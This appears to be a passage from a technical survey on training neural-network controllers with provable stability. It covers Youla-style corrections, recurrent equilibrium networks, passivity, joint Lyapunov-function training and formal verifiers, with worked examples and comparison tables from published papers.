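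In the small loop, the prediction is 1.2 times the previous state plus the previous command. Let s be the measured state x minus this prediction, and let the command be u = −0.7x + Q(s). If the model is exact, s contains only outside disturbances. Q's output then has no effect on its input, so Q adds no feedback loop that could become unstable. As long as the command does not saturate, even Q(s) = 5s keeps the loop stable, though it amplifies disturbances.

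If the true growth factor is 1.3, however, the prediction is wrong by 0.1 times the previous state, so Q's output does affect later surprises. With Q = gs, each new state is 0.6 times the current one plus 0.1g times the one before. For positive g, this is stable only if g is below 4, and at g = 5 the deviation grows by about 7% per step. The small-gain condition therefore applies again, but the limit is ten times looser than for a correction that acted directly on x, which would need a gain below 0.4 for the same plant.

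*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to nonlinear plants and uses contraction as the stability requirement. The engineer fixes a base controller and, if sensors don't measure the full state, an *observer* that estimates it, then trains only Q. If the plant is linear, or if the controller measures the full state of a nonlinear plant and has an exact model, every contracting Q with a finite Lipschitz constant gives a contracting loop. In these cases, every controller that meets the requirement can also be built from such a Q.

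Contraction can fail for a nonlinear plant with an observer and unknown disturbances. Barbara and colleagues give a one-dimensional example, x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u plus a disturbance, in which the observer runs the model without the disturbance. Under a constant disturbance of 2, two starting states lead to trajectories that never converge. The state still can't grow without bound, because the distance between trajectories stays within a bound proportional to the disturbance.

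### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Q usually has memory, so it must itself be a stable system for every setting of its weights. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021), by Revay, Wang and Manchester, introduced a network with this property. With input s, memory q and neuron outputs w, it computes

w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁q + D₁₂s + b₁),
q⁺ = Aq + B₁w + B₂s + b₂,

where σ is an activation function such as ReLU and the remaining letters are weights. Because w appears on both sides of the first equation, the computer has to solve for it at every step. If D₁₁ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones and the computer can evaluate them in order.

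The network is guaranteed to contract if its weights satisfy a certain matrix inequality. The 2025 survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* describes two ways to satisfy it. The first is to enforce the inequality as a convex constraint throughout training. The second is to use a formula that turns any list of numbers into weights that satisfy the inequality, as tanh did for k in the example above, so the network can be trained with ordinary gradient descent. The formula can also impose a chosen Lipschitz constant.

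These networks can approximate any contracting system with a finite Lipschitz constant. Barbara and colleagues note that solving for w can be slow in large networks and that sparse structures such as convolutions are hard to include. Shrinking a network's memory is one way to save computation, and *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) deals with doing this without losing the network's guarantees.

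### A racing quadrotor

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) combines these ideas in a drone. The base is a *geometric* controller, which calculates the thrust needed to correct errors in position and velocity and tilts the drone to point the thrust in the right direction. A recurrent equilibrium network receives the surprises and a list of upcoming points on the path, and outputs an extra acceleration.

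Pries and Ryll promise "universal stability guarantees" in their abstract, but their proof assumes an exact model, full measurement of the state and a base controller that already makes the loop contract. Surprises then equal the disturbances, so bounded disturbances lead to bounded corrections and a bounded tracking error. For an inexact model, they note that the network needs a Lipschitz limit and refer to other work for the details. The assumption about the base controller is also strong. Contraction at a fixed rate means halving a position error of a kilometre as quickly as one of a metre, which a drone with limited thrust can't do. The proof can therefore apply only within some region, and they don't give its size.

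In simulation, they compared the drone with the geometric controller alone and with a *model-predictive* controller, which repeatedly optimises the commands over the next second. Some paths were infeasible, meaning they required more thrust than the motors could supply. The last two rows are averages over those of the 30 runs that did not crash.

| Test | Geometric alone | Model-predictive | Geometric plus network |
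|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal loop, feasible | 0.25 m | 0.23 m | 0.20 m |
| Horizontal loop, infeasible | 2.39 m | 1.77 m | 1.42 m |
| Vertical loop, infeasible | 5.47 m | 1.06 m | 1.19 m |
| Figure of eight, infeasible | 2.04 m | 0.84 m | 1.13 m |
| Drone 30% heavier than the model | 0.89 m, 2 crashes | 0.78 m, 3 crashes | 0.62 m, no crashes |
| Sideways push of 15 N | 0.65 m, 2 crashes | 0.71 m, 8 crashes | 0.34 m, 1 crash |

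The network reduced the error on infeasible paths by 41% to 78% compared with the geometric controller, though the model-predictive controller was better on two of the three. Its advantage under the 15 N push, about twice the drone's weight, is partly due to training with constant forces of up to 20 N. The single crash is compatible with the theorem, because a bounded error can still be large enough to crash a drone. The network took 0.58 milliseconds to compute a command, compared with about 3 for the model-predictive controller and less than 0.025 for the geometric one. In a flight test with strong wind, the real drone stayed closer to a racing path with the network than with either other controller.

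### Passivity

Passivity gives a stability guarantee that does not depend on the size of the gains. A system with input u and output y is *passive* if, starting from rest, the integral of y·u up to any time T is never negative. If u is a force and y a speed, y·u is power, so a passive system can't give out more energy than it has received. Under LTH's version of the passivity theorem, a loop of two passive systems is stable if one of them is strictly passive, meaning that it always dissipates some of the energy.

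Consider a mass m at position x with speed v, and let the controller apply the force

u = −kx − d(x, v)v.

The first term is an artificial spring with a fixed stiffness k. The second is friction with coefficient d. A neural network computes d, and an exponential at the network's output keeps it positive. The total energy V = ½mv² + ½kx² changes at the rate −d·v², so it never rises. The mass can't stay at rest away from zero, because the spring would set it moving again. The loop is therefore stable for all network weights and every mass, so the engineer doesn't need to know the mass.

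The engineer must know that the plant is passive from the actuator's command to the measured speed. A slow motor or a delay shifts the force relative to the speed and can destroy passivity. The reactor isn't passive, because its own heat amplifies any deviation. Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) point out that neither the small-gain theorem nor the passivity theorem settles whether many loops are stable, because the systems don't meet the assumptions of either.

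### Projecting commands so that V falls

If a control-Lyapunov function V is available, the network can output any command û, and a final step changes it only when V would not fall fast enough. Let a and b be as in Sontag's formula: V's rate of change with no command, and the effect of one unit of command on it. To make V fall at a rate of at least λV, the final step keeps û if a + bû ≤ −λV, and otherwise replaces it by the nearest command that satisfies the inequality:

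u = û − (a + bû + λV)/b.

The engineer fixes V and λ and needs the plant's equations to calculate a and b, but places no constraints on the network.

In the small plant, the state shrinks by at least 5% per step if the command is between −2.15x and −0.25x for positive x. At x = 1, the actuator can supply only the commands in this range from −0.5 to −0.25. If the network outputs +0.3, the final step changes it to −0.25 and the next state is 0.95. At x = 2, the only acceptable command is −0.5, so the network's output has no effect. Beyond x = 2, the actuator can't supply any command that meets the requirement.

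Actuator limits also restrict the design in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) by Lu, Lin and colleagues, who derive the controller from a learned Lyapunov function V. One part of the command cancels the plant's own tendency to raise V, and the other pushes V down. They clip the first part to stay within the actuator's range. V cannot rise where the clip has no effect, but where it does, they rely on training to make V fall.

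Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, do not need a known V. They start with a network whose architecture makes V positive away from the equilibrium, and a controller made of linear feedback plus a correction similar to Sontag's formula. They then modify the closed loop to get a hypothetical system, the *surrogate*, by removing whatever part of the velocity would prevent V from falling at the desired rate. The surrogate is stable from every starting state, for all weights. The real plant may not follow it, because an actuator can change the velocity only in certain directions. Training therefore adjusts V and the controller together to make the real loop match the surrogate.

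For the real loop, the construction guarantees only local stability. This guarantee holds for all weights because the correction becomes negligible compared with the linear feedback near the equilibrium. The loop is globally stable if its mismatch with the surrogate is small enough everywhere outside the locally stable region. Pauli and Barreau checked the decrease condition on a grid and found violations only near the equilibrium, but they did not prove that these violations fall inside the locally stable region.

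The tests used two plants with two state variables each. On the first, linear feedback converged from 4 of 12 starting states in the training region, and the learned controller converged from all 12. Sontag's formula with a V derived by hand also converged from all 12 and settled in 6.4 seconds, compared with 7.3 for the learned controller. Learning V is therefore mainly useful where nobody can derive one by hand. On the second plant, a Van der Pol oscillator, the learned controller settled in 6.0 seconds, but its command peaked at 8,614. Requiring V to decrease more slowly reduced the peak to 28.7 but doubled the settling time. The method does not yet account for actuator limits.

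### What the structure costs

Before training starts, all these designs need a base controller, a passive plant or, for the surrogate method, at least a stabilising linear gain. Engineers may be unable to start without a working controller. If they already have one, they may doubt that a constrained network can improve it much.

The second difficulty is smaller if a local guarantee is enough. The method in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (Furieri, 2026) requires only a gain that stabilises the plant's linearisation, which engineers compute routinely. The paper proves that adding the output of any suitably structured stable network preserves local exponential stability, and that every smooth controller with this property has the same form. But the theorem does not give the size of the region of attraction, which could be tiny. Furieri suggests estimating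 the region with Lyapunov functions, but this requires the kind of verification that the structure was meant to avoid.

The experiments suggest that how much performance is lost depends heavily on the construction. Barbara and colleagues simulated a pole on a cart, with the pole's mass anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. Their Youla controller was stable over the whole range and performed almost as well as the best fixed linear controller designed for each mass. When they let the network react directly to measurements, with a gain limit strict enough to guarantee stability, performance dropped sharply. The same effect produced the tenfold difference in the small loop.

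Unconstrained networks did no better on that task. Many never learned to stabilise the pole, and the ones that matched the Youla controller's final cost needed much more training. Even the best became unstable in runs longer than those used in training. Furieri found something similar when a cart had to swing its pendulum around two obstacles. An ordinary network added to the linear controller became unstable and failed in one of five training runs, and its cost rose sharply in two more. A recurrent network without a stability guarantee reached about the same cost as the guaranteed design but took longer.

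The inventors of each method ran these comparisons on small simulated plants, but the results show that a stability guarantee can make training easier. Pries and Ryll also report that training an unconstrained flight controller was unstable unless they increased the task's difficulty step by step.

The Youla results for nonlinear plants do not cover an unstable plant with a limited actuator, such as the reactor. They assume a base controller that makes the loop contract from every starting state, and no such controller exists for such a plant. The engineer therefore has to prove separately that a particular Q preserves recovery from 170 °C, and the proof has to include the actuator's clipping.

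## Training a controller and a Lyapunov function together

When no ready-made structure guarantees stability over the required region, engineers can train an ordinary network as the controller and prove stability afterwards. The proof needs a Lyapunov function V, so they train a second network to represent V alongside the controller. A verifier then checks the pair. Engineers add any counterexamples it finds to the training data and repeat the process until the verifier finds a proof.

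### The loop step by step

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) describe a three-phase version in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They don't start from random weights, because joint training from there often fails. A random controller may make the closed loop unstable, and then no valid V exists for the second network to learn.

The controller first learns to imitate a *linear-quadratic regulator*. Engineers design this regulator by linearising the plant at its equilibrium and finding the gain K for which u = −Kx minimises the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all future steps. The matrices Q and R set how heavily the sum penalises deviation and effort, and a standard equation then gives K. In the small plant, weights of 1 on x² and 1.79 on u² give K = 0.7, so the small loop's controller is this regulator with its command clipped.

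The imitation phase takes 1,000 passes over sampled states. In the second phase, the controller stays fixed for 500 passes while V adapts to it. Then both train together on the loss

L(x) = ReLU(V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ),

which is zero if V falls by at least the margin δ, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Take V = x² in the small loop. At x = 2, V falls from 4 to 3.61, so the loss is zero for any margin up to 0.39. At x = 3, the next state is 1.2 × 3 − 0.5 = 3.1, so V rises from 9 to 9.61 and the loss is 0.61 + δ. Normally, training would reduce this by adjusting both networks. Here the controller already pushes with its full 0.5, so only a change in V could reduce the loss.

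Random samples easily miss small areas of violation, so every ten passes the program searches for them by gradient ascent. It starts from many random states, repeatedly moves x in the direction that increases V(x⁺) − V(x), and clips x to the permitted box. In the small loop with the box |x| ≤ 3, a search from x = 2 moves to 3 and finds the violation. A search from x = 1 moves to 0 and finds nothing, as does any search that starts within 1.36 of the origin. The method is fast, but failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists.

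That is why the third phase ends with the verifier. If it can't certify the pair, its counterexamples go into a permanent set and training resumes. This procedure comes from *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023). The training data combine fresh gradient counterexamples, a random draw from a buffer of older points, and everything the verifier has found. Training only on fresh counterexamples could distort V and the controller elsewhere in the region, while training on every point collected would become increasingly slow.

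The controller must also output exactly the command that holds the plant at its target. A car following a circle, for instance, needs a constant steering angle even when it is perfectly on course. Li and colleagues found that the published code of one early method forced this angle to zero. With the released weights of another method, the controller applied a force of 0.37 to a frictionless mass that should have been at rest. In both cases the target is not an equilibrium, so the stability claim is false. Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the correct command, which makes the controller's output at the target correct for any weights.

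### Making V positive by architecture

Penalizing negative values can make V more likely to be positive away from the equilibrium, but the verifier then has to check that it is. If the architecture guarantees positivity, the verifier only has to prove the decrease condition.

The simplest way is to add a norm. With g an ordinary ReLU network, ε a small positive number and ‖x‖₁ the sum of the absolute values of the state variables,

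V(x) = ReLU(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖₁

is positive away from zero for all weights. *Input-convex networks* replace g by a network that is convex in x, which they achieve by keeping certain weights non-negative. Their sublevel sets are therefore convex too, so they can't follow a region of attraction that bends like a banana.

A *Polyak-Łojasiewicz network*, or PLNet, is named after an inequality that rules out flat spots away from the minimum. It computes V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that scales every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V therefore lies between μ²/2 and ν²/2 times the squared distance from the equilibrium. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) instead keeps the quadratic form xᵀP(x)x and uses a network to compute a factor of the matrix P at each state.

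A positive V can still be nearly flat close to the equilibrium, where it then hardly falls and counterexamples cluster around the origin. A fixed margin δ makes this worse. In the small loop with V = x², V falls by only 0.0075 from x = 0.1, so a margin of 0.1 penalises a state from which the loop behaves correctly. Two remedies are a margin proportional to V and the norm term above, since V = |x| falls by 0.05 from the same state. When V is an unconstrained network, Ledesma Martin and Pauli add a penalty that makes it grow with distance near the origin. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, add a quadratic term and choose its matrix so that V provably falls near the equilibrium. Most other methods exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the proof and so establish only practical stability.

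Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared these architectures on an inverted pendulum and a car tracking a circular path, each with two state variables. They trained every form of V five times, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. After the verifier certified the training box, they extended the certified area outwards ring by ring, without retraining, until the verifier failed. The table gives the average area of the certified region of attraction and the average total time of successful runs.

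| Form of V | Pendulum: training box | Pendulum: extended | Time | Path: training box | Path: extended | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 259 s | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Quadratic, xᵀPx | 60 | 324 | 159 s | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |
| Input-convex + ε‖x‖₁ | 50 | 256 | 239 s | 8.7 | 13.0 | 107 s |
| Input-convex + squared norm | 34 | 212 | 359 s | 9.3 | 16.2 | 156 s |
| Unconstrained ReLU network | 40 | 194 | 243 s | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 s |
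| ReLU network + ε‖x‖₁ | 25 | 112 | 274 s | 7.4 | 8.6 | 141 s |

The PLNet was clearly best on the pendulum, where it passed the verifier on the first attempt in every run. The other network forms needed more than five rounds on average, and the input-convex network with a squared norm failed in one of five runs. But on the path-tracking task, a plain quadratic V reached more than twice the PLNet's area in half the time.

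The PLNet's advantage also doesn't seem to come from its flexibility. In a separate test with one run per setting, Ledesma Martin and Pauli kept μ at 0.5 and varied ν, which limits how far the sublevel sets can depart from circles. The tightest setting, ν = 1, gave the largest extended area on both tasks (1,511 on the pendulum, compared with 232 at ν = 16). For plants this small, it seems sensible to try a quadratic V first.

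### What each method removed, from 2019 to 2023

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) introduced the learner-verifier loop for neural controllers and removed the need to derive V by hand. The controller started from a linear-quadratic regulator and V from random weights, and the solver dReal searched for counterexamples after each round of training. dReal can return a state where the condition holds, but this only adds a harmless training point, as the *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) notes. The method worked in continuous time and, according to Wu and colleagues, only with linear controllers. The project page shows a ducted fan and a three-link balancing robot, but later researchers reported errors and trouble reproducing results beyond two state variables. Chang and colleagues also wrote the code that set the car's steering angle to zero.

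*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) removed the restriction to simple controllers by using a mixed-integer solver, which treats each ReLU as a choice between its active and inactive pieces. This made neural network controllers possible in discrete time, but the plant model had to be a ReLU network as well.

Wu and colleagues dropped that requirement by enclosing the plant's equations between linear bounds on small subregions. They also introduced the gradient search, so the slow solver no longer had to produce every counterexample. On the pendulum, training took 8 seconds on average and always succeeded. With solver counterexamples alone, it took more than 300 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs. On path tracking, using only solver counterexamples reduced the success rate from 100% to 10%. The certified area on the pendulum averaged 61, compared with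 14 for the regulator alone.

They also reported the first automatically certified controllers for a cart-pole, with four state variables, and for a planar model of a vertical take-off aircraft, with six. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found that the verification code for the aircraft had skipped parts of the region. After they corrected the code, training for the aircraft no longer succeeded.

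### Endless counterexamples and shrinking regions

All these methods required V to fall everywhere in a box chosen beforehand. If the box extends beyond the states from which the plant can recover, training can't succeed. In the small plant, x = 3 moves out to at least 3.1 under every controller. A controller that stabilises the origin must also move some positive states near the origin to smaller values. A network's command varies continuously with x, so some state in between doesn't move, and no V can fall there.

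In practice, the gradient search then keeps finding counterexamples however long training continues. Yang and colleagues saw this with a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Shrinking the box is a crude remedy, since the largest suitable box may contain only a small part of the region of attraction. They instead require the decrease only where V is below a threshold ρ, and use the loss

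ReLU(min(ReLU(V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + c₀H(x⁺), ρ − V(x))).

H measures how far the next state lies outside the box, and c₀ weights that violation. In the small loop with V = x² and ρ = 4, the last term is −5 at x = 3. This makes the minimum negative and the loss zero, so x = 3 no longer counts as a counterexample. The certified region can also extend to the edges of the box. Yang and colleagues give a plant for which a square of area 4 is invariant, while earlier methods could certify only the inscribed circle of area 3.14.

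The new loss creates a different problem because training can reduce it by shrinking the region. In the small loop, V = 10,000x² with ρ = 4 has zero loss everywhere, but the region it certifies is only |x| < 0.02. When the region shrinks during training, the loss drops quickly while fewer and fewer sampled states have V below ρ. To counter this, Yang and colleagues choose states that the region should contain and add a penalty ReLU(V/ρ − 1) for each. Choosing these states takes some care, and they use the regulator's solution as a guide. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos learn V for a fixed controller. They approximate the number of grid points inside the region with a smooth function and maximise it directly, so they have no competing penalties to balance.

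Yang and colleagues found that counterexamples found with gradients were good enough for all of training, so they ran the verifier only afterwards. This let them take on a harder problem, *output feedback*, in which the sensors don't measure the full state. They trained a third network as an observer, which predicts the next state from the plant model and corrects the prediction using the difference between actual and expected measurements. The observer is built so that an exact estimate stays exact. V has to cover the estimation error as well as the state, which doubles the number of variables. Training also needed a separate penalty on prediction errors, since the observer could otherwise become unstable.

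They obtained the first formal stability certificates for neural output feedback on two systems. One was a pendulum with only an angle sensor and a motor limited to a third of the maximum gravity torque. In the usual benchmark with full state measurement, the motor can produce eight times that torque, which makes the task much easier. The other was a quadrotor that held its height using six lidar beams, with eight variables in total. The proofs assume that only the initial state is uncertain, so they do not cover sensor noise.

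The same approach extends to plants whose parameters vary in operation. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) feeds the parameters to both the controller and V as extra inputs and searches for counterexamples over states and parameters together. A second stage enlarges the region.

### Training on bounds instead of points

A controller and Lyapunov function can be hard to verify even when they have no known counterexamples. The verifier computes an upper bound on the violation over each small box of states, and that bound can be positive even when V falls at every state in the box. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore train on the bounds. The training data are boxes that cover the region of interest, and the loss penalises any box whose bound is above zero. After each pass, the program splits each box it has not yet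 verified along the dimension that reduces the loss most. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million in 1.5 hours of training.

By the end of training, the bounds were enough to verify at least 94% of the boxes on every system, and the verifier completed the proof by splitting the rest further. To prevent the region from shrinking, Shi and colleagues sample random states and penalise large values of V whenever too few of the samples lie inside it. Unlike Yang's candidate states, this method needs no reference controller.

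The certified region was 16 times larger than that of Yang and colleagues' model for the planar quadrotor with full state measurement, and 164 times larger for the one with lidar. These factors compare volumes, and in eight dimensions 164 times the volume is equivalent to only about 1.9 times the width in each direction. The lidar quadrotor's certified region still fills only about 0.1% of the box that Shi and colleagues considered, which allows height errors of just 10 cm.

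### Zubov's equation and the two-stage method

A Lyapunov function usually certifies only part of the region of attraction, but the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found conditions that identify the whole of it. Suppose a function W on a set A is zero at the equilibrium, lies strictly between 0 and 1 elsewhere in A, and approaches 1 at the boundary of A and at infinity. If it also satisfies

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

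for some function Ψ that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, then A is exactly the region of attraction.

One can build such a W by summing deviations along the whole trajectory, as in Massera's construction, and mapping the total to the range from 0 to 1. In the discrete-time small loop, the sum of x² over all steps is 1.65 for a trajectory that starts at 1, 18.9 from 2 and 64.6 from 2.4. A trajectory that starts at 2.5 stays there, so its sum is infinite. Setting W to tanh of 0.02 times the sum gives 0.03, 0.36, 0.86 and 1 for these four starting points. W is therefore below 1 exactly when |x| < 2.5.

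Li and colleagues use this in the first stage of the two-stage method whose sampling the first section described. They train V to satisfy Zubov's equation and check its value against short simulations. The simulations can be short because the total from a state equals the amount accumulated during the simulation plus the total from the state where it ends. About 50 one-millisecond steps are often enough. From time to time, the program simulates trajectories from the estimated region and extends the training box to the farthest states that converging trajectories reach. The second stage removes counterexamples, while a penalty keeps the sublevel sets from changing much.

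Li and colleagues needed both the first stage and its sampling method on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. When they trained on counterexamples alone, or kept both stages but sampled at random, no controller passed even a test with simulated trajectories. When they used only the first stage, every controller passed that test, but a gradient search found counterexamples for all of them.

The next table gives average region volumes over five runs. The volumes mix metres, radians and seconds, so they can only be compared within a row. A dash means Li and colleagues had no result for the earlier method.

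| System (state variables) | Wu | Yang | Shi | Li, two-stage | Evidence for the two-stage region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frictionless mass (2) | – | 18 | 130 | 303 | proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor (2) | 61 | 71 | 488 | 2,947 | proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering (2) | 9 | 24 | 15 | 122 | proof |
| Cart-pole (4) | 0.02 | – | 0.93 | 306 | proof |
| Take-off aircraft (6) | – | – | 50 | 19,100 | gradient search |
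| Planar quadrotor (6) | – | 2.3 | 45 | 6.6 million | gradient search |
| Ducted fan (6) | – | – | – | 43,100 | gradient search |
| Full quadrotor (12) | – | – | – | 1.2 billion | simulated trajectories |

Li and colleagues summarise these results as regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than the baselines', although the factor for the frictionless mass is only 2.3. The factor of 150,000 is for the planar quadrotor, and corresponds to a region about seven times as wide in each of six directions. Li and colleagues proved only that trajectories can't leave a smaller sublevel set inside this region, and nobody has proved that V falls throughout the whole region.

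The largest fully proven improvement is a factor of 330 on the cart-pole, where the method of Shi and colleagues had succeeded in one run out of five. Part of the gain comes from the growing box, since the earlier methods could not certify anything outside their fixed boxes. The comparison also sets continuous-time proofs against discrete-time baselines. For the full quadrotor, longer gradient searches still found violations of the decrease condition, so the evidence comes from simulation, where more than a million trajectories all converged.

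### Training a contraction metric

Joint training can also produce a contraction certificate for following changing trajectories. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller together with a network that defines the metric, a position-dependent measure of distance. The closed loop contracts in a region if a matrix computed from the metric and the derivatives of the loop's equations has no positive eigenvalue at any state there.

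Like Shi and colleagues, they train on bounds over whole regions. They compute an interval for each entry of the matrix, and the condition must hold for every matrix within those intervals. With ten state variables, checking every combination of extreme entries would mean testing more than 10³⁰ matrices, but a theorem by Jiří Rohn reduces the number to 1,024.

The way the formula is written also affects the computed bounds, because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as independent. In a one-dimensional example, the standard form of the condition gave a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which does not prove contraction, but an algebraically equivalent form proved it by giving a range from −5 to 0.

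They tested the method on a quadrotor with ten state variables. Training began with a hundredth of the target region and enlarged it whenever the loss reached zero. After 644 seconds, training had certified the full region, which allows roll and pitch of up to 22.5 degrees. No separate verification was necessary because a loss of zero implies the condition. The certified contraction rate is slow, with the distance between trajectories halving in about seven seconds. To follow a planned trajectory, the quadrotor evaluates the controller at its actual and planned states and adds the difference between the two outputs to the planned command.

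The certificate applies only while the trajectories, and the shortest path between them in the learned metric, stay inside the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that this condition holds, and they left limits on the commands to future work. In simulation, some trajectories left the region before returning to the planned path. The certified regions above are forward invariant and take actuator limits into account, so the ten-variable result does not extend the same guarantee to a larger system.

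## Checking the decrease condition over a whole region

Training produces a controller and a candidate function V, ideally with no known counterexamples. To prove that V falls at every state in a region, verifiers calculate with whole sets of states. For example, if a program can show that V(x⁺) − V(x) is at most −0.1 for every x in a box, it has proved that V falls throughout that box.

### The condition in checkable form

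Lyapunov's theorem needs a forward invariant set, which can have almost any shape, but verifiers search boxes, which are defined by a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues therefore write the sublevel set into the condition. For a box B, a threshold ρ and a rate κ, the verifier has to prove that every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ lies in B].

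States where V is at least ρ pass the check automatically. The other states in B form a forward invariant set (see the first section), so trajectories that start there converge.

The example for the small loop uses the box |x| ≤ 3, with V = x², κ = 0.09 and ρ = 4.1. The state x = 3 moves out of the box to 3.1, but it passes because V is 9 there, which is above ρ. From x = 2, V falls from 4 to 3.61, which is below the maximum allowed, 3.64. A proof for the whole box shows that every starting state with |x| below about 2.025 converges, which includes the reactor's range from 130 to 170 °C.

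Staying in the box means satisfying two inequalities per state variable. Together with the decrease condition, that gives the verifier 2n + 1 claims to prove for n variables, each of the form "V(x) ≥ ρ, or this inequality holds". The small loop has 3 claims, and a plant with six state variables has 13.

Verification is easier if ρ is somewhat below the largest value for which the decrease condition holds. Verifiers cut the box into pieces, and some pieces contain both states with V < ρ and states with V ≥ ρ. V has to fall fast enough everywhere in those pieces, including at states slightly outside the certified set. In the example, the set ends at |x| = 2.025 and V falls fast enough up to 2.032, so pieces at the boundary can be only about 0.01 wide. A smaller ρ would allow wider pieces.

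In continuous time there is no next state, so the condition uses the gradient of V and the plant's velocity f(x). With two thresholds c₁ < c₂, the verifier proves that

- ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x) wherever V lies between c₁ and c₂ in the box;
- the velocity does not point out of the box wherever V ≤ c₂ on its boundary.

The boundary condition is simple for a box. On the face where x₁ is at its upper limit, for example, it requires only dx₁/dt ≤ 0.

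The lower threshold c₁ is needed because a trained V may not be exactly zero at the equilibrium, which makes small violations nearby unavoidable. The two conditions imply that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ and stays there. Since V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt), this takes at most ln(c₂/c₁)/κ. This result, called practical stability, is more informative than a proof that leaves out a small box around the equilibrium, because such a proof does not show that trajectories stay near the box after entering it.

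Engineers usually find workable thresholds by bisection, repeating the verification for each guess. Li and colleagues, in their work on two-stage training, instead adjust c₁ and c₂ during a single run. When the verifier finds a counterexample near a threshold, it moves the threshold to exclude that state. The pieces it has already proved remain valid, because narrowing the band between the thresholds only removes states that need checking.

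### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver looks for values that make a formula true. To prove the decrease condition, the engineer has it search for a counterexample, meaning a state in the box with V < ρ at which V does not fall fast enough or the next state leaves the box. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the condition holds throughout the region.

dReal, which Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke introduced in 2013, is the solver most often used for neural Lyapunov functions in continuous time. It accepts formulas built from arithmetic, the connectives "and" and "or", and functions such as sine, exponential and tanh. Engineers can therefore enter the plant, the controller and V without simplifying them first.

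dReal alternates between pruning a box and splitting it. Consider the small loop on 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, where the first ReLU is always active and

x⁺ = 0.5x + ReLU(0.7x − 0.5).

Since x⁺ is positive here, V = x² decreases exactly when x⁺ < x, so a counterexample must have x⁺ ≥ x. On this interval x⁺ is at most 0.7, so any counterexample must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. There the ReLU outputs zero and x⁺ is at most 0.35, which is less than any x in the range, so no counterexample exists. If pruning stops shrinking a box, the solver halves the box and continues on both halves.

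If the solver finishes, it returns either "unsat" or "δ-sat". "Unsat" means that no counterexample exists, which proves the condition. "δ-sat" means that at some state the condition either fails or comes within a tolerance δ of failing. Suppose an engineer searches for a state x between 0 and 2.5 where x⁺ ≥ x, with δ = 0.001. dReal may return any state below 0.002 or above 2.495, even though V falls at all of them. The false alarms near zero occur with any positive δ, because the decrease goes to zero at the equilibrium. Proofs with dReal therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

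dReal can handle small systems, such as the levitated ball with three state variables in the work of Hu and colleagues. It makes little use of graphics processors, and in the tests by Li and colleagues it returned no answer for a cart-pole with four.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer solver finds the largest value of an expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the box into cells and use such a solver to compute the maximum of V(x⁺) − V(x) in each. If every maximum is negative, V decreases in one step from every state in the box.

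A ReLU has two linear pieces, and a variable a that is either 0 or 1 can select between them. Let z be the neuron's input, which lies between l < 0 and h > 0 in the cell, and let r be its output. The constraints are

z = r − s, 0 ≤ r ≤ ha, 0 ≤ s ≤ −l(1 − a).

If a = 1, then s is zero and r equals z, so the neuron is active. If a = 0, then r is zero and the neuron is inactive. The encoding is exact. The limits l and h come from passing intervals through the network beforehand. A neuron whose input cannot change sign in the cell doesn't need the variable a.

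In the small loop on 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, the input 0.7x − 0.5 lies between −0.15 and 0.2. With a = 0, the change x⁺ − x equals −0.5x, which is at most −0.25. With a = 1, it equals 0.2x − 0.5, which is at most −0.3. The solver therefore returns the exact maximum, −0.25, and the state where it occurs, x = 0.5.

Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation for larger networks, because k undecided neurons can give up to 2ᵏ combinations. The solver avoids checking most of them. It lets a take fractional values to get upper bounds quickly, then discards combinations that cannot beat the best value found so far. The problem is also larger because it includes the network for V twice, once at x and once at x⁺. Ledesma Martin and Pauli used controllers with 177 parameters and Lyapunov networks with about 320 to 340, on plants with two state variables.

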